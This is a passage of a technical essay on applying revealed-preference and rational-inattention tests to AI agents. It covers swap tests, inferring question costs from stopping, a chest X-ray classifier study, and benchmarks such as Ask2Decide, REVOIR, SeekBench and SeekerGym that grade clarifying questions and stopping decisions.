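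If the agent had instead been wrong about 30% of patients at low stakes and 10% at high stakes, it would have passed, and the extra cost would lie between 0.2 and 2. The evaluator can narrow this range by adding problems with intermediate stakes. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) relates these costs to the prices in classical tests of consumer choice. In those tests, the economist observes prices and checks whether some utility explains a shopper's purchases, whereas the evaluator here knows the utility and checks whether some price for information explains the agent's decisions.

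### When more information is unavailable

An agent may also ask few questions because it can't learn more. Caplin, Martin and colleagues derive a stricter test for an agent that can choose freely among a fixed set of ways to learn. No switch on its own can then help, so G(i, i) ≥ G(i, j) for every pair of problems. If the two states are equally likely and the reward for a correct answer is the same in both, the agent must be equally accurate at every stake.

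People usually fail this stricter test. In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize, and participants were right 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% of the time, respectively. They passed the swap test, and we can bound the cost of their extra attention. Raising accuracy from 67% to 71% would have added about 0.2 percentage points to their chance of winning the prize at the lowest reward, and it added 1.6 points at the next. They made this extra effort only at the higher of the two rewards, so its cost was between those two amounts.

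Caplin and colleagues also found that higher rewards improved accuracy when people counted balls in another experiment or picked out the most common shape, although the average results for the shape task failed the swap test. They found no strong evidence that rewards mattered when people judged the size of an angle. Participants may have reached the limit of their eyesight, or improving may have taken more effort than the rewards were worth.

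The same ambiguity applies to a diagnostic agent whose accuracy doesn't change with the stakes. It may have run out of useful questions, or it may be ignoring the stakes.

### When the utility is also unknown

In these experiments, economists could assume that people preferred a higher chance of winning cash. But if the evaluator knows nothing about the agent's utility, every agent passes both tests, because any behavior is consistent with valuing all outcomes equally and so having no reason to prefer any action or information. Yamin and colleagues also had to exclude such indifference from their tests of stated probabilities.

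Excluding indifference is not enough, however. The agent that failed the swap test would pass if it cared more about errors in the problem that the evaluator called low-stakes. In fact, if there are two actions and the same share of patients is ill in every problem, any agent that diagnoses ill patients more often than healthy ones can pass. We can construct a suitable utility in two steps:

1. Choose losses for which the decision threshold equals the share of patients who are ill. The risk among diagnosed patients is then above the threshold and the risk among cleared patients is below it, so the agent passes the action test.
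2. Multiply those losses by a larger number in the problems where the agent's information was more valuable. Any swap would then move better information to problems that matter less, so it could not reduce the total loss.

The evaluator therefore has to limit how much the utility can change between problems. One way is to vary the payoffs and assume that the agent cares ten times as much when ten times as many points are at stake. The evaluator still doesn't need to know the relative weight the agent gives to missed cases and false alarms. With error rates of 10% at low stakes and 30% at high stakes, the agent would fail the test whatever that weight was, as long as it was the same in both problems and both kinds of error carried some loss.

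### Inferring costs from when an agent stops

An agent that asks questions one at a time also has to decide when to stop. Caplin and Dean (2014), in a working paper with the same title as their 2015 article, note that their test covers search and learning in several steps. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping*, develop this into a method that estimates an agent's losses by observing when it stops. The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the goals that could explain it.

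Their method treats a whole series of questions as a single source of information, because only the agent's belief when it stops asking affects its final action. They observe the agent in at least two environments where the losses from errors differ but the cost and reliability of observations stay the same. They need to know the true states and the final actions, but not the observations or how many there were.

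The method is more informative when every question has the same cost and the evaluator knows how many the agent asked on average. We can then measure losses in questions. Suppose the agent asks 2 questions in one clinic and is wrong about 20% of patients. In another clinic it asks 5 and is wrong about 10%. If both kinds of error have the same loss L, the agent's choice in the first clinic was at least as good as its alternative if

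2 + 0.2L ≤ 5 + 0.1L

so L is at most 30 questions there. The reverse comparison shows that L is at least 30 questions in the second clinic. If the agent had asked 5 questions in the second clinic and been wrong about 30% of patients, it would have failed. No positive loss could justify asking more questions to make more errors when a better strategy was available.

The comparison covers only strategies that the agent used. If it also asked eight useless questions in both clinics, the inequalities would be the same and it would still pass. Passing therefore doesn't show that an agent asks good questions.

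Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's method gives a range of losses that explain the data equally well. In a simulation with three environments and 100,000 runs, the true losses were in this range, as the theory predicts. In another simulation, with 100 environments and true losses spread evenly between 4 and 10, they chose one estimate from the range. Its error was about 4% of the size of the true losses, compared with about 24% for guessing 7 every time. However, they got the 4% figure by trying different settings and comparing the results with the true losses, which an evaluator of a real agent would not know.

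They also estimate the relative costs of different queries. In their search problem, an agent checks one location at a time until it finds a target, and the evaluator knows how often it checks each location. The diagnostic agent could similarly order blood tests and scans until it found the cause of an illness. Suppose it orders an average of two blood tests and one scan per patient in one hospital, and one blood test and two scans in another hospital with similar patients. If it minimizes its costs, a scan must cost at least as much as a blood test in the first hospital and no more than a blood test in the second. An agent that ordered more of both in one hospital than in the other would fail the test, because its strategy from the other hospital would have cost less.

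With a limited number of runs, chance can make a consistent agent fail or an inconsistent one pass. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy give upper bounds on the probabilities of these mistakes. The bounds are smaller when there are more runs and when the data are further from the boundary between passing and failing.

### Tests on a pneumonia classifier

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied the tests to CheXNeXt, a neural network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. The network doesn't ask questions, but training can lead it to extract more or less information from each image. The researchers knew its utility because they chose the loss function.

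They used 112,120 X-rays, 1.3% of them labeled as pneumonia. The loss function was the logarithmic loss, weighted by β for images with pneumonia and by 1 − β for the others, with β set to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. For each β, they trained the network 400 times and averaged its predictions.

Under this loss, the odds of the best confidence score are the odds of pneumonia multiplied by β/(1 − β), so with β = 0.99 an image with a 1.3% risk should get a score of about 57%. The network's scores closely followed this formula, so it passed the action test. A doctor who read 57% as the probability of pneumonia would greatly overestimate the risk, but the evaluator can recover the 1.3% by reversing the formula.

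The researchers then compared what the network learned under each weight, using a table of values like G(i, j) from their 2023 paper *Rationalizable Learning*. Each row below applies one loss function to the predictions from all three kinds of training, after adjusting the scores to suit that loss. The losses are in hundredths.

| Loss function | Trained with β = 0.7 | Trained with β = 0.9 | Trained with β = 0.99 |
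|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training with β = 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row. Even a developer who cared about the loss with β = 0.99 would have done slightly better by training with β = 0.7 and adjusting the scores afterwards. The network therefore failed the stricter test for free choice among a fixed set of ways to learn (p = 0.001). In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues likewise find two applications in which training on unequal losses for the two kinds of error can backfire.

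The network passed the swap test, so some cost of learning could explain the results. Using the information from β = 0.7 would have reduced the loss with β = 0.99 by 0.005, but the reverse switch would have raised the loss with β = 0.7 by 0.012. Caplin and colleagues suggest that a low β makes learning more worthwhile because it gives more weight to images without pneumonia, which are far more common. They call the implied costs "pseudo-costs" because these may be unrelated to the computing resources that training uses.

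The network passed narrowly, and when the researchers resampled their data, it passed in only 53% of the samples. In the comparison between β = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the gain from one switch cancelled more than 99% of the loss from the other. The test had some power, because the network would have failed if what it had learned were rearranged in any other order. Still, a training method that works less well with very unequal weights could produce the same pattern without any trade-off between accuracy and cost.

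In 2021, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also applied this approach to image classifiers and concluded that costly attention could explain their predictions. According to Caplin and colleagues, that study treated each classifier's utility as unknown. This makes the test easier to pass than when the researcher sets the loss function.

### What a test of language-model agents would need

None of these studies tested a language-model agent that chose its own questions. Yamin and colleagues' work on language models comes closest, but it tested whether stated probabilities matched decisions and did not estimate the cost of a question.

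A test of the diagnostic agent would need the true condition of every patient and at least two levels of stakes. The evaluator should use the same patients, questions and answers at each level and change only the points. If the high-stakes patients were also more seriously ill, the agent might consider questions a greater burden on them, and the same information would no longer have a single cost. Any limit on the number of questions should also stay the same and be high enough that it never forces the agent to stop.

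The evaluator would need a lot of data, because changes in accuracy can be small. For example, a standard statistical test needs about 1,900 separate patients at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 71% to 75%. Recording the number of questions would also let the evaluator estimate losses in units of questions, as in the example of the two clinics.

Even then, passing both tests would not show whether the agent is overconfident. Suppose two agents diagnose patients, 80% of whom are ill. One believes the risk is 98% and puts the cost of a perfect diagnostic test at 0.5 points. The other correctly believes the risk is 80% and puts the cost at 5 points. Both start ordering the test when the loss from a false alarm rises above 25 points, because 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 25 = 5.

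The evaluator could tell them apart by charging a fee for the test in the same points. If a missed case loses 100 points, both agents will diagnose unless they order the test. The highest fee that each would pay is its expected loss from a false alarm minus its own cost of testing:

| Loss from a false alarm | Highest fee, overconfident agent | Highest fee, accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.5 | 5 |
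| 100 points | 1.5 | 15 |

When the loss rises by 50 points, the overconfident agent will give up 1 more point and the accurate agent 10 more. Dividing these increases by 50 gives the probability each agent assigns to the patient being healthy, which is 2% for the overconfident agent and 20% for the accurate one. The evaluator can then work out the cost of testing from either row.

This method works only if the agent acts on the announced points, and language models often do so only partly. As with scoring rules, a point must also be worth the same to the agent whether the patient is ill or healthy.

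## Benchmarks of question-asking and stopping

To grade an agent's questions, a benchmark must define a good question, which requires an assumption about utility. Some benchmarks assign a fixed value to a good decision. Others measure only how much an answer reduces uncertainty, or compare when the agent stops with the evidence it has. An agent with different but reasonable priorities can get a low score on any of them.

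### Facts that change the plan

The Ask2Decide benchmark values a missing fact by how much an agent could lose by not knowing it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds it from 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. It can question an operator, played by a person or a language model, who knows facts about the day that the records leave out. The operator may send up to 15 messages, and the agent then submits a plan.

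Optimisation software compares each plan with the best one possible under the true conditions. The best plan has a loss of 0 and a plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the proportion by which it falls short of the best, up to 1. The regret of not knowing a fact is then

min over plans x of max(loss of x if the fact holds, loss of x if it does not)

This is the loss in the worse case for an agent that chooses the safest plan. It is zero when the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

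A fact can make the outcome worse without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so not knowing the price causes zero regret.

### One episode

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The return deadline for vehicle 1 is 11:40 in the records. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today, that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, and that no ride may last more than 25 minutes.

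1. If the agent asks whether there are any other constraints, it learns nothing, because the operator answers only questions about specific objects.
2. If it asks when vehicle 1 has to be back, it learns about the 10:00 deadline.
3. It submits a first plan, which determines its main score.
4. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it up to twice. The benchmark scores the last plan separately.

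For an agent that knows only the records, the 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353, because the shortest plan that meets it is 35.3% longer than the shortest plan that ignores it. For an agent that already knows the other hidden facts, the regret is only 0.007. The ride limit's regret is instead higher for the second agent, at 0.141, than for the first, at zero. The deadline for vehicle 2 has a regret of zero for both agents and serves as a control, since it sounds just as important as the deadline for vehicle 1.

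The value of asking about a fact depends on how probable the agent considers it, as well as on regret. Suppose the agent knows only the records and believes with probability π that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The plan that ignores this deadline has an expected loss of π, because it fails if the deadline applies. The safe plan has an expected loss of 0.353 × (1 − π). Asking about the deadline removes the smaller loss, so it is worth 0.01 when π is 1% and never more than about 0.26. An agent that thought an early return very unlikely, and didn't want to waste the operator's time, could reasonably skip the question.

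### What the control facts show

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. The table shows the average number of questions, the average losses, and the share of relevant and control facts that the operator disclosed before the first plan.

| Model | Questions | First plan | Last plan | Plan with all facts given | Relevant facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
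| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models planned much better when they had all the facts, so most of the loss came from missing information. First plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks.

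The losses alone don't show why a model asked too few questions. GLM may not have noticed that facts were missing, or it may have preferred to submit a plan and wait for objections. Agents are told that their first plan will be carried out and that they should ask questions beforehand, but the benchmark sets no penalty for asking. If each question added 0.045 to the loss, Gemini would tie with GPT-6.1 Sol, and at 0.06 GLM would have the lowest total loss of the four models.

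The control facts help because a general dislike of asking questions should reduce questions about relevant and control facts alike, so it cannot explain why an agent that asks many questions doesn't favor the relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 11 percentage points more of the relevant facts than of the controls, but the 95% confidence intervals were wide (42–63% for relevant facts and 30–53% for controls). On 17 larger tasks, it learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the controls.

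This is evidence of poor targeting, but an agent can have a good reason to ask about a control fact. The 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 doesn't change the best plan, but a 9:00 deadline might have, and the agent doesn't know which it is until it asks. A fairer control would be a question for which no plausible answer changes the plan. Tang and colleagues calculate regret over several plausible values in some of their earlier tasks, and could do the same for the controls.

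### Putting a price on questions

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for each question from the utility of the final action. A language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, suggests questions, and predicts the answers and how each would change those probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain exceeds the penalty, and otherwise acts.

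One study tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, and identifying one of 15 diseases earned 10. A question that raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points is therefore worth 0.03 points in the animal game and 0.3 in the diagnosis task. If asking it deducts 0.1 points, the agent should ask it only in the diagnosis task.

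The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points when the penalty for each question was high. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The method did not need separate tuning for each task and penalty, as the confidence thresholds did. This result is more useful than the high scores, which are unsurprising because the method received the utilities and penalties used to grade it.

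The diagnosis task gives no points for any wrong answer, however serious the mistake. Suppose an agent believes that a patient has a 99.5% chance of a harmless condition and a 0.5% chance of cancer. A question that would settle the matter adds 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 points to its expected score, so if asking deducts 0.1 points, it should not ask. If the agent gives a missed cancer an extra loss of 100 points, the question is worth 0.55 points to it, so it asks and its average score falls by 0.05. The evaluator could avoid penalising this caution by giving each mistake its own loss and stating those losses in the prompt.

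### Better answers or sharper beliefs

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same principle in a method called REVOIR. One of their tests uses CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A language model plays a user who has one meaning in mind, and another grades the final answer from 0 to 1. Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1 at twice the limit.

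REIGN, a variant of REVOIR used for comparison, values a question by how much it sharpens the agent's beliefs about the user's meaning, whether or not this improves the answer. The table shows the number of questions and the answer score for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at four of the seven pairs of word limits.

| Word limits (agent, user) | REVOIR | REIGN |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 1.9 questions, 0.537 | 2.0 questions, 0.526 |
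| 200, 100 | 4.0 questions, 0.544 | 5.3 questions, 0.540 |
| 300, 150 | 5.2 questions, 0.550 | 8.2 questions, 0.529 |
| 400, 200 | 5.6 questions, 0.553 | 9.1 questions, 0.536 |

REVOIR scored higher at all seven pairs, but by less than 0.03 each time. Such small differences are weak evidence of better answers, because the grading model agreed with human annotators in only 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers. It is clearer that REVOIR asked fewer questions. REIGN kept asking as long as it could easily narrow down the user's meaning, even when its answers had stopped improving.

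### When acting first is reasonable

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the user correct a wrong answer, so that answering became another way to get information. At word limits of 200 and 100, REVOIR then asked 1.7 questions instead of 4.0 and received 1.3 corrections. The other methods asked more questions than before. REIGN's best score was now slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.577 against 0.569), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

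Ask2Decide would mark down an agent that relied on corrections in this way, because its main score excludes everything after the first plan. That is appropriate if a bad plan sends a driver to the wrong place, but if the operator only has to glance at a draft, submitting one may be quicker than asking eight questions.

The value of acting first also depends on how helpful the corrections are. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which people played the operator. After a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7%. The researchers therefore built a simulator based on the human sessions, and it left out the fact 48% of the time. A benchmark whose simulated users always explain what went wrong makes acting first look better than it would be with real people.

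Long answers can replace questions too. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked nothing and answered the Santa question by listing the actors from several versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than those of every method that asked questions. The grading did not penalise length, so the scores did not account for the effort a reader would need to find the right name.

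### Scores over a range of costs

Nobody knows how much of an answer's quality a user would give up to avoid one question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore calculate

answer score − α × number of questions and corrections

for many values of α. They conclude that REVOIR does best when α is above 0.008 if the answer ends the conversation, and above 0.002 if the user can correct it.

The table applies this formula to some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B when the answer ends the conversation. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. This version generates 20 responses at each turn, takes a majority vote on whether to ask or answer, and uses the best response from the majority.

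| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 20 responses | 0.564 | 0.508 | 0.395 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 0.553 | 0.497 | 0.386 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.479 |
| REIGN, highest word limits | 0.536 | 0.446 | 0.264 |
| Answer without asking | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

A different method is best in each column. Once the penalty per question exceeds about 0.022, answering immediately beats all seven published REVOIR settings, although lower word limits might make REVOIR competitive again. A curve over α lets users find the best method for their own penalty, which a single ranking would hide.

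### Rewarding information about the goal

Other researchers reward information without pricing questions or specifying what decision the information is for. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to interrupt a customer-service agent with questions for the user. They tested it on τ-Bench, which simulates retail and airline customers with incomplete requests. The reward for a question is

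(1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

where the goal is a written description of what the customer really wants, L is its length in tokens (pieces of words), and P is the probability that the model assigns to that description. Asking nothing earns zero.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success across the two domains rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8% with 1.3 questions per task. Before training, the same small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and average success was 14.9%. The retail improvement of 1.8 percentage points is only about two of the 115 test tasks. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, which is better evidence that the questions helped.

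The trained model asked few questions even though they were free. An irrelevant exchange can distract a language model and lower the probability it assigns to the true goal, so the reward discourages distracting questions, but not questions that only waste the customer's time. In a separate test that varied the maximum number of questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits.

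The reward also weights every token of the goal description equally. If the description has 20 tokens and an answer raises the probability of one decisive word, such as "refund" rather than "exchange", from 50% to 100%, the reward is (ln 2)/20 ≈ 0.035. An answer that does the same for ten tokens of a delivery address earns ten times as much, even if the agent could have looked up the address. Training would therefore favour a model that asks for the address over one that asks only what it needs to choose the right action. Control questions like those in Ask2Decide would reveal this problem, because they ask for facts that are part of the goal but don't affect the action.

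### Training a model when to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure information about the correct answer instead of the whole goal. They also reward the choice of whether to ask, using training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear:

| Model's choice | Ambiguous question | Clear question |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for clarification | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Answers directly | −0.3 | 0 |

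These numbers imply a decision threshold. If the model gives a question a probability a of being ambiguous, asking instead of answering directly changes its expected bonus by

0.6a − 0.3(1 − a)

which is positive when a is above one third. The rewards for information and for a correct answer can shift this threshold, but multiplying all the bonuses by the same number cannot. A model for busy users might reasonably ask only above 60%, but this part of the reward would train it to ask more often.

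The method was tested on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Before this stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B never asked for clarification. Afterward, it asked on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.581 to 0.795. With ReAct prompting instead, the model asked more often about clear questions (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%).

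About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of the trained model's requests for clarification would have concerned questions that were clear. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much users mind unnecessary requests. A developer could find out by training with several penalties for such requests and reporting the results for each.

### Stopping when the evidence is good

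A search agent also has to decide when it has found enough to answer. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, grade this decision in a benchmark called SeekBench. Their ideal agent answers if and only if its evidence is both clear and sufficient to answer the question.

To compute their "calibration error", they take the gap, at each level of evidence, between how often the agent answers and how often the ideal agent would. They then average these gaps, weighted by how often each level occurs. The measure doesn't involve stated probabilities. The table shows the results for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B on seven question sets.

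| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but gave no answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| With examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training greatly reduced unsupported answers but hardly changed the overall error. Part of the reason may be that the measure counts extra searches as errors. Suppose an agent has poor evidence for four turns, finds good evidence on the fifth, then checks it once more and answers on the sixth. It had good evidence on a third of its turns and answered on only half of those, so its error is 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.17. An agent that had poor evidence on all five turns and guessed on the last would have an error of 0.2. The two scores are close, even though an agent that expects a wrong answer to do serious harm has good reason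 to check again.

Whether the ideal is right also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. The earlier scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts λ for a wrong one. Under that rule, an agent that must now answer or give up, and has nothing else to go on, should answer with good evidence only if λ is below 0.316/0.684 ≈ 0.46, and without supporting evidence only if λ is below about 0.09. The ideal rule is therefore right only for penalties between 0.09 and 0.46.

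An agent with a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, should usually give no answer, but SeekBench would count it as overcautious for this. Shao and colleagues could instead announce several penalties and, for each one, compare the agent's decisions with how often its answers are right at each level of evidence.

### Asking how much is still missing

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's estimate of its progress from its decision to stop. The agent receives the summary of a Wikipedia article or of a survey of machine-learning research, then writes search queries to find the passages of the full text. Its score is the share of passages it finds. The best of the six models tested, none of which is a leading model today, found 42.5% of the passages on Wikipedia and 29.2% in the surveys.

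The agent must also estimate what share of the material it has found. Kim and colleagues correct these estimates with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin around new estimates. If 90% of past estimates were within 15 percentage points of the truth, an estimate of 70% becomes a range of 55–85%. A user who needs at least 60% of the material can stop the search once the bottom of the range reaches 60%. For all six models, the ranges met the target of containing the true share 90% of the time, and the larger reasoning models needed the least correction.

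The user therefore decides how complete the search must be, and the agent's wish to finish or continue doesn't determine when it stops. The correction works whether the agent misjudged its progress or exaggerated it, as long as new cases resemble past ones. Coverage alone is a weak measure of skill, because a range of 0–100% always contains the true value, so the evaluator should also report how wide the ranges are.

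The main score still has a utility built in. It counts every passage equally and does not penalize longer searches, so an agent that finds the few most important passages and stops will score poorly. Kim and colleagues define an optional bonus for stopping early, which multiplies the score by γ^(t − M), where t is the step at which the agent stops, M is the maximum number of steps and γ is at most 1. For example, if the maximum is 20 steps, one agent might find 30% of the passages and stop after 10 steps, while another finds 42% in 20 steps. The second agent scores higher with γ = 1, the value used in all the experiments. With γ = 0.95, the first scores about 0.50 and the second 0.42. Reporting both results would show how much the ranking depends on the value of time.

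### Whose costs should count

Many developers would say that a deployed system should follow its user's priorities, whatever its own preferences are. If a hospital would rather have ten extra questions than one missed case, an agent that asks too few questions fails the hospital, whether from overconfidence or reluctance to bother patients. A benchmark that scores agents by the hospital's priorities can measure that failure even when the agent's utility is unknown.

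This is a good argument for using a fixed utility to choose between systems, but the utility has to be the user's, and researchers sometimes set the penalty for asking questions for other reasons. In a second test of REVOIR, on household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty at only 0.0005 per question because the methods they compared it with didn't account for one. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A household that found questions very annoying might still prefer an agent that asked none.

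The argument is weaker when a developer wants to know what to fix. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions on CondAmbigQA when it could choose whether to ask and its reasoning effort was above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used its extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. It may also have become overconfident about the user's meaning, or judged that questions were a nuisance. Its score doesn't show which explanation is right.

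An evaluator also can't fairly fault an agent for ignoring penalties it doesn't know about. Stating the penalties may not be enough, since models adjust only partly to announced penalties for wrong answers. REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by using a separate procedure to compare the value of a question with the penalty for asking it. The model's tendency to avoid questions then can't directly determine when questioning stops, but it could still affect the probabilities and simulated answers used in the calculation.
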